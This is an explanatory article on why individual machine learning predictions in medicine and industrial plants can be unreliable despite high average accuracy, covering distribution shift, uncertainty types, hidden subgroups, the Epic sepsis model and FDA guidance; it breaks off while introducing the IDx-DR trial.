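# Reliability requirements for individual machine learning predictions in healthcare and industrial control

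## What it means for one prediction to be reliable

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A case is a single input, such as one patient's scan or one reading of a plant's sensors. Most classifiers are now built with machine learning. Engineers gather cases whose true class they know, called training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers match the known classes as closely as possible. They then test the program on other cases with known classes, which they kept out of the training data. The share it classifies correctly is its average accuracy.

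Average accuracy describes a whole population of cases, but a doctor or plant operator has to deal with a single case. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, remark that a patient cares much more about how reliable a test result is in her particular case than about how reliable the test is on average. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), three researchers at GE, consider the problem in both industrial control and healthcare in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*. They define reliability as the degree to which one can rely on a model's result to be accurate, and per-case reliability applies this definition to one prediction. They also warn that a model with very good average performance can still do irreparable damage through a single mistake.

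### From a case to a decision

A classifier usually works in two steps. It first computes a score for the case, typically a number between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as confidence whether or not that is justified. It then flags the case if the score is at or above a threshold. People choose the threshold, and a very small difference in a score near it can change the decision. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who would choose a biopsy if the risk of prostate cancer were 0.05 or more. The fitted model estimated the risk at 0.051, so the patient would choose a biopsy, but when they averaged over the models that the same data could plausibly have produced, the risk was 0.047, so the patient would not.

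A two-class classifier makes a false positive when it flags a case without the condition, and a false negative when it misses a case with it. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the classifier leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance.

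### Two patients and a plant

Suppose a hospital's classifier reads retinal scans for a disease that needs urgent treatment, and its average accuracy is 98%. The screen shows a score of 0.97 for each of two patients. Patient A is a typical case, scanned on the machine that supplied all the training data. Patient B was scanned on a different manufacturer's machine.

In the other example, a classifier at a chemical plant uses temperatures, pressures and flows to output a score for "dangerous state". The score is currently 0.03, which an operator might well read as 97% safe.

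Patient B is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is used on and those it was trained and tested on. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) distinguishes two of its forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but a given input still means the same thing, which is mostly what happens with a new scanner. In label shift, the classes become more or less common but each class looks as it did before, which is mostly what happens when a model moves from a screening programme to a specialist clinic, where far more people are ill.

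A new scanner can sharply raise a model's error rate. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018) describe a system they built to recommend how urgently to refer eye patients. It made 55 wrong referrals on 997 patients scanned with the familiar machine, an error rate of 5.5%, about level with the two best of eight human experts. On 116 patients scanned with another manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. The part of the system that maps tissue had labelled the unfamiliar appearance of the scans as extra layers of the retina. After the team retrained that part with 152 scans from the new machine, the error rate fell to 3.4%.

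More recent work finds the same weakness. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on mammograms from Hologic machines to identify women with dense breast tissue. Its AUC was 0.98 on Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56, hardly better than chance, on General Electric images. The drop therefore depends on which machine is new, and nobody could have predicted its size from the Hologic results alone. Some newer models are less sensitive to such changes. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a February 2026 study of tumour slides, compared several foundation models, which are large networks that others adapt to their own tasks. Four of the models lost accuracy when the training and test slides came from different scanners, while the accuracy of two others, TITAN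 and UNI-v2, stayed consistently high.

The score often does not fall on unfamiliar input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied a very common type of neural network, which divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. Inputs far from the training data fall in regions that extend without limit. There, the gap between the outputs for the different classes generally keeps growing with distance, and the last step of the computation turns a large gap into a score close to 1. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a scan cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the result does not predict Patient B's score. But it does mean that a score of 0.97 is no evidence that the case is familiar.

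Virani and colleagues saw something similar with a network that classifies the stability of a power grid, a fair stand-in for the plant. On ordinary test data, 66.1% of cases scored above their cut-off for a confident answer. The important result is that this share rose to 93.3% after they added heavy random noise to the inputs, when it should have fallen sharply. The network was right on only 43.3% of those confident answers, but that figure means little because inputs that noisy barely resemble real grid states.

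### Chance and ignorance

A prediction's uncertainty can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty arises because cases with the same recorded features have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about how a coin will land, but only the uncertainty about the word can be removed, by looking it up in a dictionary.

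Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what data one records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two classes that overlap when plotted on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is added, which removes uncertainty that had looked irreducible. Similarly, the human experts in De Fauw and colleagues' eye-clinic study made better referrals when they had a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes as well as the scan.

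To measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, researchers often train several networks and compare their predictions. The usual measure is entropy, which for two classes is 1 bit when the probabilities are 50:50 and 0 when one class is certain. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part. If ten networks all give one class a probability of 0.5, the total and the average entropy are both 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric, as with a coin toss. If five networks give that class a probability of 1 and the other five give it 0, the averaged prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each network's own entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

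Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the field uses the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" incoherently, because researchers want to talk about more than two things: how uncertain a model is, how much of that uncertainty further data would remove, how variable the data are, and how well the model performs. They also point out that, with limited data, the entropy difference is only an estimate of what more data would remove, and it can be far off. For example, ten networks that all learned from one make of scanner could agree about Patient B's scan and all be wrong, and the calculated epistemic uncertainty would then be close to zero. The two words are still useful for asking what kind of remedy might help, but they do not give an error rate.

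### Four things "reliable" can mean

Calling a prediction reliable can mean any of four things. In the table, f is the classifier, x is the case being classified, and y is its true class. X is a case drawn at random from those the classifier is used on, and Y is its true class.

| Claim | In symbols | Can anyone check it before the outcome is known? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is usually right | P(f(X) = Y) is high | Yes, on labelled past cases, if future cases resemble them |
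| It is usually right on cases like this one | P(f(X) = Y), given that X resembles x, is high | Only where enough similar labelled cases exist |
| This prediction would survive small changes in data or input | f′(x′) = f(x) for slightly different training data and inputs | Yes, and without any labels |
| This prediction is correct | f(x) = y | No |

The claim that the classifier is usually right is the easiest to support and the least specific. Its accuracy figure, 98% in the example, is the same for Patient A and Patient B, even though only Patient A belongs to the population on which it was measured.

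To claim that the classifier is usually right on cases like this one, someone has to check how it performs on similar cases. Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, use two criteria from earlier work. The density criterion is met when the training data contain similar cases, and the local fit criterion is met when the model's errors on those cases are small. *Opening the black box of machine learning in radiology*, a 2020 paper, proposes showing the radiologist the nearest annotated cases. A new scan may have many close neighbours that agree, many that disagree, or no close neighbours. Patient A's scan has many that agree. Patient B's has none, so there are no data to show whether the classifier does well or badly on such scans. The check also depends on how similarity is measured. A measure based on age and symptoms could match Patient B to hundreds of training patients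 and miss the one difference that matters.

A prediction can be sensitive to small changes in the training data as well as in the input. Riley and colleagues fitted a model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack to data from 500 patients, then refitted it to thousands of resampled versions of the same data. One patient's estimated risk was 0.24 in the original model, but the estimates from the refitted models had a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. The estimates varied far less when the model was trained on 40,830 patients. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example of sensitivity to the input, in which a classifier correctly labels a scathing film review negative but labels it positive after one "this" is changed to "that".

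Such a test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it can run while the patient is still in the room. In the eye study, the system's five separately trained tissue-mapping networks produced strongly different maps on scans from the unfamiliar machine, which gave a warning before any outcome was known. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because an error caused by the training data will remain however often the data are resampled.

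Users can find out whether a prediction was correct only afterwards, if at all. De Fauw and colleagues had to use clinical records created after the scans to establish the right referral for each of their 997 patients. In an industrial plant, if an operator shuts down a reactor because of a warning, no accident happens, and it may never become clear whether one would have happened otherwise.

A prediction can also be correct without being reliable. In *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions*, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2024) construct a small example with two test points far from all the training data. The classifier gets one right and the other wrong, and nothing available beforehand distinguishes them, so Shahbazi and Asudeh call both predictions unreliable and the correct one lucky. Conversely, where outcomes vary among cases with identical features, a prediction can have all the support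 available in advance and still be wrong. Riley and colleagues explain that if the five-year risk of death is 0.3, about 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics will die within five years, but the model cannot identify which ones.

### What the prediction is for

How much support a prediction needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a missed case does harm M and a false alarm does harm F. If p is the probability of the condition, acting is the better choice when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is above F / (F + M). A patient who wants a biopsy at any risk of 0.05 or more is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If an explosion at the plant would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown, the threshold for shutting down is about 0.001. A score of 0.03 is thirty times that threshold, so a prediction of "97% safe" would be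 a reason to shut down, provided the score is calibrated and can be read as a probability. Bickford Smith and colleagues generalise this in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* by measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, so two people who face different losses may need different measures.

The harm from a wrong prediction also depends on what can prevent it, which differs across three roles a classifier can have. In one, the classifier advises a person, as when a doctor sees a suggested referral and decides whether to follow it. A wrong suggestion then does harm only if the doctor accepts it, and she may have the notes and the patient in front of her. This safeguard is real but imperfect, since all eight experts in the eye study agreed on only 63.5% of cases, even with all the information.

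In an autonomous decision, a program acts on a prediction without a person checking it first. For example, the program may book a patient for routine observation or open a valve. Every error takes effect, although a follow-up appointment or a separate protective system may still catch it later.

Such a protective system is called a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines it as a function meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. The definition covers medical equipment as well as industrial plant. If the reactor classifier has this job, it matters most when something else has already failed. A false negative then may leave people nearby with no protection from the hazard,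 while a false positive causes a shutdown.

The same document grades uses of AI by their influence on the safety function, separating AI that can make the automated decision inside a safety-related system from AI that only supports it, for example with diagnostics. In KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, which discusses a draft, Steimers and Bömer objected that these levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system. They have a point, since a classifier that protects a small pump and one that protects a reactor can be given the same level.

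A safety function also has to work in the very cases for which a learned classifier is likely to have the least training data. Plants operate normally nearly all the time, so nearly all their records describe normal operation. The Bureau of Indian Standards text warns that a model is wrong where its training data leave out important cases, and that continued training on common data can lead it to miss extreme but critical conditions. A dangerous plant state may therefore be poorly represented in the training data, like the scanner in Patient B's case.

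## What average accuracy leaves out

A classifier's average accuracy is the average of its accuracies in different subgroups, weighted by their size, so a small subgroup barely affects it. Suppose a classifier makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, an average accuracy of 98%, but is right only 70% of the time on a subgroup of 500. That subgroup accounts for 150 of the errors, leaving 50 among the other 9,500 cases, where accuracy is about 99.5%. A patient in the subgroup has a 30% risk of a wrong answer, nearly 60 times the risk for other patients.

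A model with 98% overall accuracy makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. If all 200 fell in a subgroup of 500 cases, accuracy there would be 60%. If a subgroup makes up a share w of all cases, 98% overall accuracy guarantees only that accuracy in the subgroup is at least 1 − 0.02/w, and it guarantees nothing once w is 0.02 or less. As Shahbazi and Asudeh explain, the guarantees of learning theory concern the expected error on random cases from the population the training data came from, so a model can satisfy them while doing badly on minorities and outliers.

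### When the condition is rare

Accuracy can also differ greatly between the cases a classifier flags and those it leaves alone. Take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, for a condition with a prevalence of 1%, meaning that 1% of the people tested have it. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 495. So 585 people get a positive result and only 90 of them, about 15%, have the condition. This share is the positive predictive value. With prevalence p, it is

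p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

The test's average accuracy is about 95%, which is lower than the 99% a program would score by never flagging anyone, since only 1% of patients have the condition. A positive result from the same test is much more likely to be correct at a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition, with a positive predictive value of 82%.

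The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the prevalence changes. They often change, because a clinic with more ill patients usually also has a different mix of patients. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues add that the prevalence in a test set may differ from the prevalence in use, which may be unknown beforehand. They recommend reporting performance over a range of plausible prevalences, and say that researchers rarely do so.

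### Subtypes inside a labelled class

Some subgroups are hard to find because nobody has labelled them. A class such as "lung cancer" includes tumours that differ in appearance and risk, but the training data may give them all one label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They studied a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994, and had a radiologist sort the 643 fractures in the data by location and appearance. The network's sensitivity was 98.1% overall, but 91.1% on 81 cervical fractures, which lie in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on 38 subtle fractures. Doctors would presumably most want a second reader for the subtle fractures.

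Bad labels can have a similar effect. The same researchers trained a network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware, and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked just 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network had learned from many mislabeled images. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that the weaker performance matters much in the clinic, since degenerative disease is seldom urgent.

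Researchers found a more dangerous gap in a network's performance on a widely used set of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network was meant to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network had apparently learned to detect the drain, which was present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. Researchers call a feature that goes with the label in the data but is not the condition itself a shortcut. Because of this shortcut, the network did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger, than on patients doctors had already treated.

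### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a US company whose software holds the records of about half of American patients, sells a model that computes a sepsis risk score for each hospital patient several times an hour. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an external validation, which is a test on patients from outside the population that supplied the training data. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of them with sepsis. According to the summary in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and a specificity of 83%. Its sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

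Epic had reported better figures. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from other hospitals ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. So a higher prevalence, which raises the positive predictive value in the formula, came with patients who were harder to classify.

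The model also seems to have used a shortcut. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers reexamined the model's scores for 77,000 adults, varying which predictions they counted. The AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they kept only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as tests and antibiotics, in which case an alert would be of little use to those doctors.

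Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Each hospital system can also tune the model on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For each health system, they chose the threshold that gave a sensitivity of 60%.

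| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score threshold | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and most of its advantage remained when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The differences between sites are still large. MetroHealth has a better specificity than Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. At these thresholds, a score of 25 would trigger an alert only in Michigan. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version as of August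 2025.

A good overall AUC can also come mostly from easy comparisons. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and found an AUC of 0.89. But 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. They made up most of the patients without sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below the seriously ill, which raised the AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors find the decision difficult, 10% had sepsis and the AUC was 0.75.

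The alerts can still help. In a study at MetroHealth, emergency patients whose care teams could see Epic's warnings got antibiotics sooner, and spent more days alive and out of hospital, than patients given usual care. Alerts that are usually wrong can be worth having if checking one takes a few minutes and missing a case can be fatal. But Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, and a hospital has to decide whether its staff can do that without starting to ignore the alerts.

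### New bearings and new operating conditions

Industrial classifiers fail in similar ways. Many researchers have trained classifiers to recognise damaged bearings, the parts that let a machine's shaft turn smoothly, from their vibration. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler et al., 2025) reviewed 18 such papers from 2025. All reported results above 94%, and five reported 100%. However, eight had divided their recordings between training and test data at random, and nine by a condition such as load or speed. Either method can put recordings of the same bearing in both sets, so a classifier can do well by memorising which bearings were damaged. In earlier studies, accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to about 40–60% when classifiers were tested on bearings that were not in the training data.

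The drop could also have happened because keeping some bearings back for testing left fewer for training. To rule this out, Vieira and colleagues kept each trained classifier fixed and changed only the test data. In a simulation with 48 bearings, they calculated that no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy by using the real signs of damage. One classifier exceeded that limit on new readings from its training bearings, which it could do only by recognising the bearings. On unfamiliar bearings, it did worse than a simpler classifier that had scored lower in the flawed test, so an engineer relying on that test would have chosen the worse classifier.

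A few studies of one public dataset seem to have kept the training and test bearings separate and still report strong results, including one accuracy of 98.3%. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. They did find that adding more bearings to the training data helps, so a factory that replaces its bearings would learn more by asking how many different bearings a model was trained on than how many recordings.

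A plant can also change while its equipment stays the same. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test problem, has six operating modes, which differ in the ratio of its two liquid products and the rate of production. Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process*, trained networks to identify 28 faults from 34 sensor and control signals in one mode, and then tested them in the others. The networks worked well in modes similar to the one they were trained on, but did much worse in mode 2, whose data differ most from the rest. This is because, for some faults, the way the signals vary together changes drastically between modes 1 and 2. Training on several modes generally helped.

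Some detectors learn only what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm at anything else. They have the same problem, because normal operation also differs between modes. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. Unlike hospital staff, plant operators choose the mode, so they can at least check whether anyone has tested the classifier in it.

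### Errors that differ in cost

Average accuracy treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equal errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sensor readings come from a dangerous plant state. One classifier never raises an alarm, so it makes 200 errors. Another catches all 200 dangerous readings but also raises 200 false alarms. Both are 98% accurate. If, as in the earlier reactor example, a missed danger does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown, the first classifier does 1,000 times as much harm as the second.

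Cabitza and colleagues object that researchers often use an arbitrary threshold of 0.5, which is right only if false positives and false negatives are equally bad. They also criticise choosing a model by its AUC, which covers every threshold, including many that no doctor would use. They prefer to compare models within the range of thresholds that doctors consider acceptable.

The harm from an error can also differ between subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious forms of a disease are usually less common than mild ones. Like dangerous plant states, these serious forms may be scarce in the training data, and they will hardly affect the classifier's average accuracy.

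### Problems after release

Recalls give some idea of how often problems appear only after a product is in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 of the recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of manufacturer and other factors.

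Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. But the estimates are very uncertain because only 43 devices had been recalled. For a typical device, Ren and colleagues estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 4.9% without a study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%), and the intervals overlap almost entirely. Recalls are also a crude measure of wrong predictions. Some concern hardware or the way people use a device, and a classifier that fails on a small subgroup may never prompt a recall.

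### Whether subgroup reporting is enough

Reporting accuracy for each subgroup as well as overall helps, and regulators ask for some of this. Separate figures for patients with and without chest drains would have shown that the pneumothorax classifier was unfit for finding untreated cases. But such figures are often missing. Of the 43 recalled devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 had a reported clinical study, and only one of those studies gave results by sex and only two by age.

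Even complete reporting by sex, age and race could miss subgroups in which a model performs poorly. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the sepsis model's AUC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and between 0.88 and 0.92 for every racial group. A hospital that looked only at these figures would have had no reason to suspect that the AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Wong and colleagues likewise found no major disparities by age, sex, race or ethnicity, although the model's performance varied widely across health systems.

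Dividing a test set into more subgroups soon leaves too few cases in each. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 cases has fewer than ten per combination on average. Even a single attribute can leave too few. Dutta and colleagues list 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics. One of them had sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, and the AUC was 0.80. Under another standard definition there was also one case, but the AUC was 0.04. An obstetrician can learn nothing about the next patient from either figure. Combining small subgroups gives steadier figures, but it again averages over the differences that subgroup reporting was meant to show.

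A model may also fail on a subgroup that nobody has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that dividing cases by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly notes that failures important to patients do not always correspond to the information developers have.

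Software can search for unlabelled subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal representation of them. A drain appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few, so a person comparing the two groups could have spotted the problem. The same method did not usefully separate the subtypes in the limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* suggests that such searches can fail because training encourages a network to ignore variations irrelevant to its task, so its internal representation may not keep the differences that would identify the subgroup.

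A person's case also belongs to many subgroups, each with a different accuracy, and someone has to choose which subgroup's figure to use. No list of subgroups can stay complete, because new treatments and previously unseen diseases keep adding to it. In the retinal example, even if the hospital reported its classifier's accuracy for every scanner in its test data, it would have no figure for Patient B, whose scanner is not among them.

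## What medical device regulators ask for

Before the classifier went on sale, a medical device regulator would ask the manufacturer how it performs on patients in general who are scanned on Patient B's make of scanner. In the United States, the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the fullest account of what the regulator wants. It is draft guidance for companies that apply to sell such devices, and its recommendations would not be binding even in final form. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA made finalising the draft a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

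Most companies apply through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A device with no such predecessor can go through a De Novo request. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires the most evidence.

### Performance across a population

The FDA recommends testing a finished model on patients whose data was not used to build it, generally from different hospitals. It suggests that three or more US sites in different regions may be appropriate. One reason is that data can contain shortcuts, like the chest drains in the pneumothorax classifier's images. If one camera took all the pictures of diseased patients, a model can learn to recognise the camera, and testing it on data with the same flaw will not reveal the problem.

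The manufacturer should set its criteria for success before the study starts, and report measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with 95% confidence intervals. The lower limit of the interval, not just the estimate, usually has to meet the goal, so a small study needs a better result than a large one to pass.

The FDA gives the example of an invented device that screens for "Disease X" using a 10-second electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The imaginary study has 25,000 patients from five health systems, and 5,000 of them have the disease. The device succeeds if the lower limits of its confidence intervals are at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, and it meets both requirements. It finds 4,200 of the 5,000 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 84% (82.9% to 85.0%). It also flags 3,400 people without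 the disease, so its positive predictive value is 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%).

This narrow interval means that the manufacturer knows the device's average sensitivity to within about one percentage point. A study ten times as large would shrink the interval to about a third of its width, but the device would still miss 16 of every 100 people with the disease, and the next patient's risk would be unchanged.

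The FDA also asks for results by subgroup, including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and equipment, including the brand of camera. A manufacturer following this advice would report its retinal classifier's results separately for each brand of camera in the study. The study needs enough members of a subgroup for a statistically conclusive result only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Otherwise, the FDA asks only for an effort to include a reasonable number.

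The sensitivity reported for a small subgroup can be very imprecise, as the FDA's Disease X example shows. Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of the study, or 75 people. If the disease is as common among them as in the rest of the study, about 15 have it. The FDA gives a sensitivity of 83.6% for this group but leaves the confidence interval blank because the data are fictitious. With 15 real patients who had the disease, the interval would run from roughly 60% to 95%.

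### What the FDA asks about single outputs

Some of the recommendations relate more directly to individual predictions, including one on precision, which the FDA divides into repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, for example with the same patient, operator and device. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions change in predefined ways, such as a different operator. The manufacturer summarises the variation as a standard deviation or as a percentage of the average output. The FDA notes that small shifts, rotations or changes of light can alter a model's classification of an image, and that this may be common in apps that photograph skin with an ordinary phone.

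A device can pass a precision study by giving the same wrong result every time, because the study tests only stability. Not every device needs a precision study. Repeated X-rays would expose patients to more radiation, and a monitor that tracks changing blood pressure cannot repeat a measurement of the same state.

The FDA also wants information on the uncertainty of a device's outputs. Manufacturers should explain any calibration of the model, and devices that predict a patient's future may need an analysis of whether their probabilities match observed outcomes. The public summary of an application should describe the statistical confidence of predictions where applicable. These recommendations mainly cover what the manufacturer tells the FDA and the public, so a doctor may not see a probability for each patient. The Disease X device reports only that the disease is present, that it is unlikely,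 or that the recording failed a quality check, so a patient just over the threshold gets the same message as one far above it.

Quality checks of this kind can make a device look more accurate than it is. Suppose two skin apps use the same model, which is right on 95% of 900 clear images and 60% of 100 difficult ones. App B accepts all 1,000 images and gets 915 right, or 91.5%. App A rejects 80 of the difficult images as too poor to read. It gets 867 of the remaining 920 right, or 94.2%, so it appears more accurate even though it gives fewer correct answers. The FDA describes a comparison like this and recommends reporting how many cases the quality check rejects. It also recommends a worst-case calculation that counts every rejected case as an error, which would lower App A's accuracy to 86.7%.

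Labelling offers the most direct protection for Patient B. The label should list the compatible input devices and the accepted ways of taking the images, describe the patients in the development data, and state known limitations. If the training data contained few patients with a rare form of a disease, a doctor should know that when the model predicts this form. If the hospital found that Patient B's scanner was not listed, it would have a reason not to use the classifier for her. This check applies to individual cases, but it works only for properties that somebody thought to list. The FDA also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

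### Risk management and the doctor's part

The FDA recommends that manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer identifies what could go wrong, estimates the risks, reduces those that are unacceptable and evaluates the risk that remains. The FDA also refers manufacturers to a companion document, AAMI CR34971, which applies the standard to machine learning.

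For a classifier, the probability of harm is roughly the probability of a wrong output multiplied by the probability that a wrong output leads to harm. If a retinal classifier misses 2 of every 1,000 patients, and a later appointment catches half of those in time, 1 patient in 1,000 comes to harm. Both factors are averages over patients, so a risk file based on them has the same weakness as average accuracy. A manufacturer can make separate estimates of both for a known hazard, such as an unsupported scanner, but only after identifying that hazard. ISO 14971 also leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas industrial functional safety standards set numerical targets for failure rates.

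The second factor depends on the people who use the device. When a model only advises a doctor, the FDA emphasizes how well the two perform together. In medical imaging, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how well doctors do with and without the device. Such a study can show that doctors make fewer mistakes on average with the device, but not that a particular doctor will notice a particular wrong answer. The FDA concedes that users may be unable to easily verify a complex neural network's recommendations. It adds that tools meant to explain a model's output can seriously mislead users if the manufacturer has not tested them.

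### The IDx-DR trial

The FDA authorised its first autonomous diagnostic AI system, IDx-DR, in April 2018. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. It gives a result without an eye specialist looking at the pictures. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, the result is a recommendation to refer the patient to a specialist. Otherwise, the result is a recommendation to screen again in 12 months.

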